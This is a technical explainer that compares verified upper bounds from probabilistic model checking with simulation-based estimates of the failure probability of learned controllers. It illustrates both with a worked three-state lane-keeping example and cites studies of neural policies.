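# Verified bounds and simulation estimates of the safety of learned controllers, and why their numbers differ

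## Two ways to put a number on a controller's safety

A learned controller is a control policy produced by training rather than by hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, and it maps observations, such as a camera image or a measured distance to the lane edge, to actions, such as steering left. Anyone who wants to put one in a car or an aircraft will eventually have to say how likely it is to fail. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) separate three tasks: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They connect the third with acceptance and certification. Technical standards for safety-critical systems often build on "safety integrity levels", which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure (Kwiatkowska,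 Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*).

A controller's failure probability can be bounded by a proof or estimated from simulated runs. The proof requires a model checker, a program such as PRISM or Storm that computes the probabilities of properties over all runs of a model. According to the PRISM manual, this technique requires "the construction of a precise mathematical model" of the system. A verified bound is a number that the failure probability in that model provably does not exceed. For a simulation estimate, an engineer lets the controller drive through many sampled runs in a simulator and reports the share that fail. The estimate comes with a confidence interval because another batch of runs would give a slightly different share. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats sampling-based estimation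 and formal methods within a single framework.

### The closed loop

A controller works in a loop. It receives an observation and chooses an action, the machinery carries out the action and moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position partly determines the next observation. This makes the controller's safety harder to judge than the accuracy of an image classifier, whose answer to one picture has no effect on the next. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise checks, which test whether the policy picks an unsafe action in a given situation, from multi-step checks, which follow the policy and its environment together over time. They point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety through errors that compound over a long horizon.

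A safety figure has to refer to complete runs of the loop, because the quality of single decisions can differ widely from the safety of whole runs. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had large language models write the weights of small neural networks, without training, and then checked the networks with Storm. In one task, a simulated taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states on his list but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. In a version of the task without the fuel rule, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their errors were in states that did not affect the outcome. The networks were tiny (two hidden layers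 of 32 neurons), but the need to measure complete runs does not depend on network size.

### From choices to a chain

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and each action available there, the probabilities of the possible next states. A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the model contains. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

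A small invented example is enough to show all of this at work. A vehicle drives along a lane and is always in one of three states: Centre, Edge or Off. Off means that it has left the road, which is unsafe and final. Its sensors reveal the state exactly. The controller can hold its course or correct it, and the model contains these probabilities:

| State | Action | What happens in one step |
|---|---|---|
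| Centre | hold | 0.9 stay at Centre, 0.1 drift to Edge |
| Edge | correct | 0.9 return to Centre, 0.1 go Off |
| Edge | hold | 0.5 stay at Edge, 0.5 go Off |
| Off | none | stay Off |

The probabilities describe no real machine, and every result for this vehicle is plain arithmetic on them.

The table does not yet contain a failure probability, because the chance of going Off depends on what the controller does at Edge. A policy specifies the controller's actions. The simplest kind assigns one available action to each state, and Gross describes such a policy as deterministic (exactly one action) and memoryless (the choice depends only on the current state). Fixing the policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024)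 defines a Markov chain as an MDP with exactly one action in every state.

The trained controller in the example holds at Centre and corrects at Edge. Its Markov chain has the same three states but omits the row for holding at Edge. That row applies again whenever the wheels receive an action other than the one the controller intended.

A stochastic policy gives each state a distribution over actions, so the chain averages the table's rows for that state, weighted by those probabilities. If the controller has a memory, as a recurrent network does, its action depends on more than the current state. The construction still works, but the states of the chain are then all the possible histories of the MDP, as *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) explains, and these vastly outnumber the MDP's own states.

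A model checker can also analyze the MDP without fixing a policy, in which case it returns a range of probabilities. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* uses `Pmin` and `Pmax` for the smallest and largest probability over all policies. For the vehicle, the policies covered by `Pmax` would include ones that hold at Edge. `Pmax` would correctly describe what the vehicle could do under some controller, but would provide little information about the trained one.

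### Start, horizon and unsafe set

The failure probability is the probability that a run from a given start reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps, called the horizon. It has no definite value unless the start, the set of unsafe states and the horizon are all specified.

Model checkers need the question in a formal language, and the usual one is Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL). Its central operator, P, attaches a probability to a statement about runs. The letter F stands for "eventually" (or "in the future"), and a step bound on F sets the horizon. For the vehicle the question is

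`P=? [ F<=10 "off" ]`

or, in words, "what is the probability that the vehicle is Off at some point within ten steps?" Replacing the question mark with a threshold turns the query into a yes-or-no property. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) has an example that fits the vehicle almost word for word: whether the probability of reaching the unsafe area within 10 steps is smaller than 5%. That would be `P<0.05 [ F<=10 "off" ]`.

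The formula specifies the unsafe set and the horizon, and the model specifies the initial state. If a model has several initial states, PRISM returns the range of values across them for a numerical query, and treats a threshold property as true only if it holds from every one. Two teams could therefore get different answers from the same formula just because their models have different initial states.

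### Ten steps from Centre

The calculation works backwards from the horizon. The probability of failure is 1 from an unsafe state and 0 from a safe state with no steps left. Otherwise, it is the average of the probabilities of failure from the possible next states with one step fewer left, weighted by the probability of moving to each state. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* give this recursion for step-bounded properties in general.

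Write c(k) for the probability of going Off within k steps from Centre, and e(k) for the same from Edge. Both are 0 for k = 0. After that,

c(k) = 0.9 × c(k−1) + 0.1 × e(k−1)

e(k) = 0.9 × c(k−1) + 0.1 × 1

where the 1 in the second line is the probability of failure for a vehicle that is already Off. One step from Centre cannot end Off, so c(1) = 0, while e(1) = 0.1. With two steps, c(2) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three, c(3) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. Seven more rounds of the same arithmetic lead to the last row:

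| Steps | From Centre | From Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.165 |

Starting from Centre, this controller has an 8.0% probability (0.08025 before rounding) of failing within ten steps. It meets a requirement of "at most 10%" but not the 5% requirement above.

Listing trajectories gives the same number. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* defines the value of such a property as the sum of the probabilities of all the finite trajectories that satisfy it. Within two steps there is only one, Centre–Edge–Off, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A third step adds Centre–Centre–Edge–Off, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the sum is 0.019 as before. For ten steps the list has 88 entries, even in a model with three states, and it grows quickly with more steps. The recursion avoids the list because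 it stores only one number per state. The slides from RWTH Aachen show that, once the unsafe states have been made final, each round multiplies the transition matrix by a vector. Computers do this efficiently, which is part of why model checkers can handle chains far larger than this one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a study of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than ten billion states.

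In this chain, changing any one of the three ingredients changes the failure probability substantially. A vehicle that starts at Edge has a ten-step failure probability of 16.5%, about double the 8.0% from Centre. Over a hundred steps from Centre, the probability is about 60%, and with no horizon it is 100%, because a vehicle that keeps risking the edge eventually leaves the road. If the requirement also treated Edge as unsafe, the ten-step probability from Centre would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). These figures are consistent with 8.0% because they measure different things about the same controller on the same road.

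The taxi networks in Gross's study show the same dependence. All six networks written for two jobs completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, two of the six succeeded with probability 0. Their faults were in states that a run reaches only after the second job, which the original property did not cover.

### Two claims about one vehicle

With three states and ten steps, the recursion gives the exact value, so neither a bound nor an estimate is needed. Gross makes the same point about Storm, which computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, rather than estimating it from sampled paths, as a simulation would. Exact calculation is seldom possible for real controllers. A steering network takes continuous positions and speeds as input, so a verifier typically has to group them into cells and compute an upper bound instead.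 A proof that the vehicle's failure probability is at most 12% could be sound even though the true value in the model is 8.0%. An engineer who simulated ten-step runs from Centre might count 74 failures in the first thousand and 88 in the next, and both counts would be consistent with 8.0%.

These differences arise even when everyone agrees on the model. The 8.0% also depends on assumptions that the example made without discussion: the network's output at Edge counts as the action "correct", that action is always permitted, and the road behaves as in the table. Later versions of the example will change one such assumption at a time. Each change will alter the ten-step figure from Centre, although the trained controller stays the same.

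## How a verified bound is computed

When a model has finitely many states, a program can build the controller's Markov chain by running the network once in every state that the controller can reach. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies with the model checker Storm, does this. It passes the initial state to the network to get an action, looks up that action's possible next states and their probabilities in the model, and adds them to the chain. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. It skips actions that the policy does not choose, and it does not look beyond states in which the question is already settled, such as a crash. Storm then solves the finished chain numerically.

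### Exact results for finite models

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a blood bank's orders of platelets, which expire within about five days. Each state of his model contains the day of the week, the number of units with each remaining shelf life, the pending order, and whether the next step is an order or a day's demand. He trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. He penalized both shortages and expired units.

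The full MDP had 1,684,220 states, but the chain for the trained network had 5,209. Storm computed a 2.9% probability that the stock would be empty within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) and a 1.1% probability that the store would be full, which signals likely waste. It also computed a 1.5% probability that the stock would go from five or more units to zero without passing through a lower level, so about half of all stockouts would come without the warning of a lower stock level.

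Storm also found that the best possible ordering policy in the full MDP has a stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion. Reporting this `Pmin` as the trained network's stockout probability would have been very misleading.

In his study of networks written by language models, Gross modelled environments with 17 to 16,496 states. The smallest is a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, where a step goes in the intended direction only 33% of the time and otherwise moves the agent sideways. Every network written for it reached the goal with probability 0.822, the highest any policy can achieve. These probabilities cover all runs of the chain, including the rare ones, so they need no confidence interval. Gross allowed for Storm's small numerical error by setting each required probability 0.0001 below the optimum.

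### When value iteration stops too early

Part of the numerical error is ordinary rounding. A more serious error can arise when the question has no horizon. Model checkers often use value iteration, which repeats the recursion from the ten-step example. Ten rounds give the answer for a horizon of ten steps, but without a horizon there is no last round. The program usually stops once a round changes the values by less than a threshold, which most probabilistic model checkers set to 10⁻⁶ by default.

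Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, point out that this threshold has no formal relation, in general, to the error in the result. In their small example, the value for the initial state rises from 0.4 to 0.42 in the fourth round. With a threshold of 0.05, the program stops there, although the true value is 0.5.

The vehicle is a more extreme case. Without a horizon, its failure probability is 100%. Value iteration starts at 0 and gives values from Centre of 0, 0.010 and 0.019 after one, two and three rounds. In the third round, the values for Centre and Edge both change by 0.009, so a program with a threshold of 0.01 would stop and report a failure probability of 1.9%. With the default threshold, it would stop at about 99.99%. That error is harmless here, but it is still about a hundred times the threshold.

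Value iteration starts from 0 and approaches the answer from below. Its result for a failure probability without a horizon is therefore a lower bound, even if the program prints it as the answer, and can make a controller look safer than it is. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, researchers first demonstrated the problem on artificial examples and later found it in benchmarks and real case studies.

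One remedy is interval iteration, which runs a second calculation downwards from 1 and stops when the two are close enough. Optimistic value iteration, proposed by Hartmanns and Kaminski, starts with a guessed upper bound slightly above the ordinary result and uses further rounds to confirm or reject it. Sound value iteration derives upper bounds during the calculation, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents it as a reasonable alternative to interval iteration. It can be much faster. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a Markov chain on which iteration from both sides needs 682 rounds to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶, while the sound variant needs one. Storm can also calculate with exact fractions, but this takes longer and is practical only for smaller models. Anyone who reports a verified figure without a horizon should therefore say which method produced it.

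### From states to cells

Verifiers group states into cells because no program can query a steering network at every position and speed. Each cell is usually a box with an interval for each variable, and the verifier computes one bound that holds for every state inside it.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an agent that crosses a slippery square with a pit in the middle. The agent can choose up, down, left or right. It moves one unit in the chosen direction with probability 0.7, or in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1.

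The calculation starts with a neural-network verifier, a program that proves facts about a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. For each cell, the verifier determines which actions the network could choose somewhere inside it. A cell well inside the region where the network moves up has "up" as its only action. If a cell straddles the border between "up" and "right", the method treats both actions as possible at every point in the cell.

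The method next considers where each movement can lead. When every point in a cell moves up by one unit, the cell's image is a box of the same size one unit higher, which may overlap several cells of the grid. The method assigns the whole probability of that movement to the overlapping cell with the highest failure bound, and does the same for each of the other movements. Finally, if several actions remain possible in the cell, it uses the one with the highest resulting failure probability.

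In symbols, let A(C) be the set of actions that remain possible in cell C. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i after action a, and let Nᵢ(C, a) be the set of cells which that outcome can reach from some point in C. Write B(C, k) for the bound on failure within k steps. It is 1 for every cell that overlaps the unsafe set. For all other cells B(C, 0) = 0, and for k of at least 1

B(C, k) = max over a in A(C) of Σᵢ pᵢ × ( max over D in Nᵢ(C, a) of B(D, k−1) )

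Katz and colleagues write this recursion without the step count k, which a finite horizon requires.

Induction on k proves that B is an upper bound. Let F(s, k) be the true probability of failure within k steps from a state s in cell C. If s is unsafe, then C overlaps the unsafe set and B(C, k) = 1. If s is safe and k = 0, then F(s, 0) = 0. Assume that the bound holds for k−1 steps from every state. The network chooses some action a at s. A(C) contains a, because the verifier removes only actions it has proved impossible. Outcome i leads to a state in one of the cells in Nᵢ(C, a), so by assumption the failure probability from there is at most the inner maximum. Multiplying by pᵢ and adding the outcomes shows that F(s, k) is at most the sum for action a. The outer maximum is at least as large as that sum, so F(s, k) ≤ B(C, k).

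The proof requires a finite number of outcomes, with the same probabilities throughout the cell, and a verifier that never rules out an action the network might take. Where the probabilities vary within a cell, a model can use intervals of probabilities instead. The network does not have to be smooth, small or well trained.

The two maxima are also the two sources of slack. The outer one creates policy slack because an action that the network takes in one corner of a cell counts as possible throughout the cell. The inner one creates transition slack because every point in the cell is assumed to move to the worst cell that any of them could reach. Katz and colleagues call these "policy overapproximation error" and "worst-case transition error".

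Smaller cells reduce both, but a uniformly fine grid quickly becomes too large. Katz and colleagues therefore start with one cell that covers the whole input space and split a cell only if more than one action is possible in it and it exceeds a minimum size. Calling the verifier takes a lot of computation, so they can first run the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different actions, the cell needs splitting and they can skip the call. The resulting cells are small along the borders between actions and large elsewhere, which mainly reduces policy slack. To reduce the error further, they also split safety-critical cells during the recursion.

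### The vehicle with a coarse cell

Suppose now that the vehicle's position is continuous and that Centre, Edge and Off are cells. The trained controller corrects almost everywhere in the Edge cell but would hold its course in one thin strip. No run from Centre ever enters the strip, so the true ten-step failure probability is still 8.0%. But the verifier examines the cell as a whole and finds that both actions are possible.

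For Edge, the recursion now takes the larger of two values:

- correct: 0.9 × B(Centre, k−1) + 0.1
- hold: 0.5 × B(Edge, k−1) + 0.5

Holding gives the larger value at every step. The bound for Edge is therefore 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two, and 1 − 0.5ᵏ after k. The equation for Centre has not changed, so B(Centre, 2) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and B(Centre, 3) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.12. Continuing to ten steps gives these values:

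| Steps from Centre | True failure probability | Verified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 56.4% |

The bound of 56.4% is correct, but it is seven times the true value. It equals the vehicle's `Pmax` because the computation allows both actions at Edge, so the bound no longer depends on which action the trained network takes there.

Splitting the Edge cell lowers the bound to 8.0% if the strip becomes its own cell and no movement from another cell overlaps it. But if the verifier calculates that a drift from Centre lands in a region that includes the strip, the recursion assigns the entire drift probability of 0.1 to the strip. The bound then stays at 56.4% until the cells are fine enough for the verifier to show that the strip is unreachable.

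Transition slack can raise the bound even when the controller's action is certain. Suppose only "correct" is possible at Edge, but the region where a successful correction can end still overlaps the Edge cell. The recursion must then treat the vehicle as staying at Edge, and the ten-step bound from Centre is 26.4%. The two kinds of slack do not simply add up, because if holding is also possible, the bound is 56.4% again. Holding is the worst action, and none of its outcomes return the vehicle to Centre.

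### Deep reinforcement learning from 2020 onwards

Bacci and Parker computed bounds of this type for a pendulum and for a cart that balances a pole in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The physics in their models was deterministic, and the randomness came from faults in the machinery that made an action run twice instead of once with probability 0.2. Their controllers had three hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

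One way to find where a network chooses a given action is to add a layer whose output is negative if the network chooses that action and positive otherwise. A program then calculates an interval certain to contain this output for all states in a box. If the interval is entirely below zero, this proves that the network always takes the action in that box, and if it is entirely above zero, that the network never does. If the interval contains zero, the program cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. The result is an MDP whose states are boxes, and its maximum failure probability is an upper bound on the real controller's failure probability in the model.

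The method gave a bound of zero for some regions of starting positions, so failure from those positions was impossible within the horizon of 7 steps. That horizon was much shorter than the controllers' training episodes, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, the MDP grew to about 225,000 states after 50 rounds of refinement. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

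Katz and colleagues followed a year later with the recursion and adaptive splitting, which they applied to networks for aircraft collision avoidance. More recent work deals with systems whose equations are unknown. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers finite models of stochastic systems, including ordinary MDPs and models with intervals of probabilities. These models can still contain slack. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds a model with intervals of probabilities from sampled data and a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. Using this limit can enlarge the calculated regions so much that the model contains transitions that never occurred in the data. These are transition slack if the real system cannot make them, but finite data alone cannot rule them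 out.

### Certificates

Another kind of proof uses a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state and whose properties imply that failure is unlikely. This proof doesn't require a finite model. The idea comes from gambling. If a player starts with one coin, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games, the probability of ever holding 20 coins is at most 1 in 20.

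A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. The gambler's fortune is one. Ville's inequality states the general rule: if X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on form a supermartingale that is never negative, then for every positive number λ

P( X ever reaches λ ) ≤ E[X₀] / λ

If the player stops as soon as the fortune reaches λ, the expected fortune still cannot exceed E[X₀]. The fortune is at least λ in runs that have stopped and at least 0 in the others, so λ times the probability of stopping is at most E[X₀].

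To apply this to a controller, one needs a function V that behaves like the fortune as the system runs. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, give the conditions for what they call a stochastic barrier function. For a failure bound of q, they amount to the following:

- V is never negative.
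- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/q in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most 1/q, its expected value after one step is no higher than its current value.

The bound comes from tracking the value of V along a run and holding it at 1/q once it reaches that level. This value is a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/q with probability at most 1 ÷ (1/q) = q. A run cannot enter the unsafe set without V reaching 1/q, so the failure probability is at most q. For a bound of 5%, V must be at least 20 in every unsafe state.

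The argument does not depend on the number of steps, so the bound holds for runs of any length. Chatterjee and colleagues see this as the main difference from abstraction methods, which apply to finite horizons. It is an advantage for a system that can stay safe forever, but the vehicle eventually leaves the road with probability 1, so the conditions can hold only with q = 1.

Over a finite horizon, the expected value of V may rise slightly at each step, as long as the bound includes the total rise. Suppose V is 0 at Centre, 1/11 at Edge and 1 at Off. From Centre, the expected value after one step is 0.1 × 1/11 = 1/110, a rise of 1/110. From Edge, it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, also a rise of 1/110. Adding 1/110 to V for each remaining step gives a supermartingale, because the added term falls by 1/110 at each step and cancels the expected rise. This sum is 10/110 at Centre with ten steps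 left, and at least 1 whenever the vehicle is Off. By Ville's inequality with λ = 1, the ten-step failure probability is at most 10/110, or 9.1%.

This is close to the true 8.0%, and the proof consists of three values and one allowance. If V can depend freely on the number of remaining steps, the best choice is the failure probability that the recursion calculates, which makes the bound exactly 8.0%. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about this link between the two methods.

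With three states, we can check such a function by hand. For a continuous system, Chatterjee and colleagues train a second neural network as V, and a verifier then has to prove the conditions for infinitely many states. Their certificate is stronger because it also proves that the system reaches a target, and its expected value must fall strictly until the system does. The verifier checks this on a grid of points, where the expected fall must exceed a safety margin equal to the grid spacing times a constant. The constant reflects how fast the system, the controller and V can change between neighbouring points, so the margin covers all the states in between. Since there is no known general formula for the expected value of a neural network's output, the verifier splits the range of random disturbances into small pieces and uses them to calculate an upper bound on that value.

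If the check fails at a point, that point is added to the training data and the second network is trained again. The same loop can also train the controller, or it can leave an existing controller unchanged and search only for V. The loop may never find a V that passes. This is only weak evidence against the controller, because a suitable function may exist that the training did not find, or the grid may have been too coarse to confirm a good one. Certificates therefore also have slack, which comes from the choice of V and from the margin.

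### What the bound assumes and how far it scales

All these calculations prove a bound for a model of the system. The bound holds for the real system if the model's transition probabilities are right, the run starts in one of the stated initial states, and the machinery carries out the action that the verifier read from the network. A shield that blocks some actions would change which action is carried out. Chatterjee and colleagues also assume a bounded state space and a known limit on how sharply the system can respond to small changes.

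The platelet study gives concrete examples of such conditions. Its demand figures come from one regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and Gross warns that a policy verified on them may not transfer to other hospitals. The model also excludes daily demand above 20 units and scales up the remaining probabilities to compensate, which slightly distorts the frequency of very busy days. The unsafe set, "empty", covers only states with no units in stock after a step. If demand exceeds the stock while an order is pending, some patients go without platelets, but the delivery arrives in the same step, so the state does not count as empty. The 2.9% is exact for the event as defined, but it leaves out these shortages, which may matter more to a hospital.

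Larger systems are hard to verify because they have so many states. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, one with four has 100 million, and one with six has a trillion. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a trade-off between slow algorithms that produce small finite models and faster ones that produce very large models. The network is also difficult to analyze. Marzari and colleagues note that exactly verifying a network's outputs is NP-hard, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. They add that methods for calculating which regions a system can reach over time give more conservative results as the horizon grows. The vehicle's bound also becomes more conservative over its ten steps.

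Certificates don't need a finite model, so they could work for systems that are too large to divide into cells. Recent work includes *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026), which deals with models whose probabilities contain unknown parameters. But someone still has to find the function and prove that it satisfies the conditions everywhere. Marzari and colleagues argue that when the function is a neural network, verifying it has the same scaling problems as verifying the controller. The grid in Chatterjee and colleagues' method also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

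## How a simulation estimate is computed

Simulation avoids the exponential growth in cells and grid points because it never has to cover the state space. An engineer draws a starting state, lets the controller run until it fails or reaches the horizon, and records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. After n runs, the estimate is the average of these records:

p̂ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

The engineer needs only the outcome of each run, so the network can be any size and the simulator can be a black box. Detailed simulators take longer per run, but the number of runs required doesn't depend on the number of state variables. If the starting state varies, p̂ estimates the average failure probability over the chosen distribution of starts. In the example, every run starts at Centre.

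### The error of a count

Each record behaves like the toss of a biased coin that shows 1 with probability p, the true failure probability. The variance of one toss is p(1 − p). If the runs are independent, the variance of their average is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 ten-step runs end Off. With 0.08 as the estimate of p, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points. With this many runs, the estimate has a nearly normal distribution, so about 95% of such estimates lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The estimate is therefore 8.0% plus or minus 1.7 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs.

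This textbook interval, called the Wald interval, is unreliable for very safe controllers. If no run fails, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval contains only the value 0. A controller that fails with probability 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so the 95% interval would miss the true value in at least 37% of such batches. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) requires a sound method's intervals to contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. The Wald interval and several other common ones do not meet this standard.

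They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the value of p at which 80 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which 80 or fewer would. For the vehicle, this gives 6.4% to 9.9%. The whole interval is below 10%, so this batch supports the claim that the controller meets a 10% requirement. A batch with 88 failures would have been inconclusive, because its interval extends to 10.7%.

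### Choosing the number of runs

Engineers often want to know how many runs they need before they start. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is sufficient for every possible p. For n independent records of 0 or 1, it limits the probability that the estimate is too high by ε or more:

P( p̂ − p ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The same limit applies to an estimate that is too low, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Let δ be the acceptable probability of such an error. Setting 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

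n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The right-hand side is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,444.4, so the engineer needs 18,445 runs.

This is more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues calculate that the Clopper–Pearson interval needs 9,701 runs for the same precision in its worst case, where half the runs fail. For a failure probability near 8%, the normal approximation gives an estimate of about 2,800. But the engineer doesn't know this probability in advance, and may be tempted to keep adding runs until the interval is narrow enough.

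That stopping rule is unsound, even with an exact interval. A batch that by chance contains too few failures also has a narrower interval, so the rule tends to stop when the estimate is too low. Budde and colleagues surveyed statistical model checkers and found that, of the ten tools that let users specify a precision for a probability, only two used a sound method by default. One sound alternative is to use part of δ on a first batch to get a rough range for p, then calculate the size of a second batch from the worst value in that range.

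### When no run fails

If p is the failure probability, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this outcome would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support a bound of 0.3%, and no amount of further analysis of the same thousand outcomes can reduce it to one in a million. (The 3 applies to an upper bound alone. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval keeps 2.5% for each end and extends to about 3.7/n.)

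To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails in at most one in a million runs, an engineer needs about three million runs with no failures. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. To pass reliably, the controller has to be considerably better than the target. A controller that fails on average once in ten million runs, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million runs.

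Simulation time then becomes the main obstacle. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared two learned controllers in a car-racing simulator where a run took up to a minute. At one minute each, three million runs would take 5.7 years on a single machine. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

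### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies this kind of counting to a formal model and a temporal property. For `P<0.1 [ F<=10 "off" ]`, the program generates runs of up to ten steps, checks whether each one reaches Off, and uses the results to decide whether the probability is below 10%. It needs to store only the current state of a run, not a value for every state. If the property has no horizon, the program needs a way to detect when a run can no longer fail. Stopping the vehicle's runs after 100 steps would give an estimate of about 60% instead of 100%.

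A yes-or-no property can take fewer runs than an estimate. The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses after every run and stops as soon as the evidence favours one of them strongly enough. To test the 10% requirement, an engineer could compare a failure probability of 9% with one of 11%, and accept either answer if the truth lies between them. After n runs with f failures, the likelihood ratio is

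L = (0.11/0.09)^f × (0.89/0.91)^(n−f)

Each failure increases L by 22% and each safe run reduces it by about 2%. For error probabilities of about 5% in each direction, the test rejects the controller when L reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and accepts it when L falls to 1/19. If no run fails, the test accepts the controller after 133 runs. At the vehicle's true failure probability of 8.0%, the test takes about 680 runs on average, while a test of fixed size with the same error probabilities needs about 2,400. However, the test only decides whether p is above or below one threshold and does not estimate p.

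Gros and colleagues developed deep statistical model checking for neural policies. Whenever the MDP offers a choice, the program runs the network and takes the action it selects. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes their test case, a driving task in which a car must reach its goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The method can treat the network as a black box, but it still requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. It samples from the same kind of chain that COOL-MC builds and Storm solves exactly, so it is useful when that chain is too large to store.

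Sampling is possible here because the network resolves every choice. A program cannot draw a random next state until it knows which action's probabilities to use, whereas an exact model checker can take the maximum over the actions, as in the bound for the Edge cell. Budde and colleagues turned MDPs into Markov chains for their experiments by choosing uniformly at random among the available actions. If a program did this for the vehicle at Edge, it would sample a chain with a ten-step failure probability of 28.1%, compared with 8.0% for the trained controller and 56.4% in the worst case. A very large sample would estimate the 28.1% accurately, but that is the failure probability of a controller that chooses at random at Edge, not of the trained controller.

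### Rare failures

When the failure probability p is small, an estimate accurate only to within one percentage point is useless, so the standard error should be judged as a fraction of p. For n ordinary runs, this relative error is √((1 − p)/(pn)). If p is one in a million, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 million runs. Rare-event methods are designed to reach the same precision with far fewer runs.

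Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. The engineer weights each failing run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The vehicle's only route to failure within two steps, Centre–Edge–Off, has a probability of 0.01. If the engineer raises the probability of each of its two moves to 0.5, a quarter of the runs fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The expected estimate is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which equals the original probability. The altered simulator needs one thirty-third as many runs as the original to reach the same precision.

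A poor alteration can produce an estimate that is wrong but looks precise. Suppose the horizon is three steps and the engineer raises the drift probability at Centre to 0.99, leaving the altered probability at Edge at 0.5. Nearly every run now drifts at once. The route that stays at Centre for one step before drifting contributes 0.009 of the true 0.019, but it appears in only about one altered run in 200. The route does not appear at all in 61% of batches of 100 runs. In those batches the estimate is typically about 1.0%, with a calculated margin of 0.2 points, although the true value is 1.9%. In the remaining batches, one or more very large weights push the estimate far too high. The estimate is correct on average over all batches, but an engineer who has only one batch cannot rely on that average.

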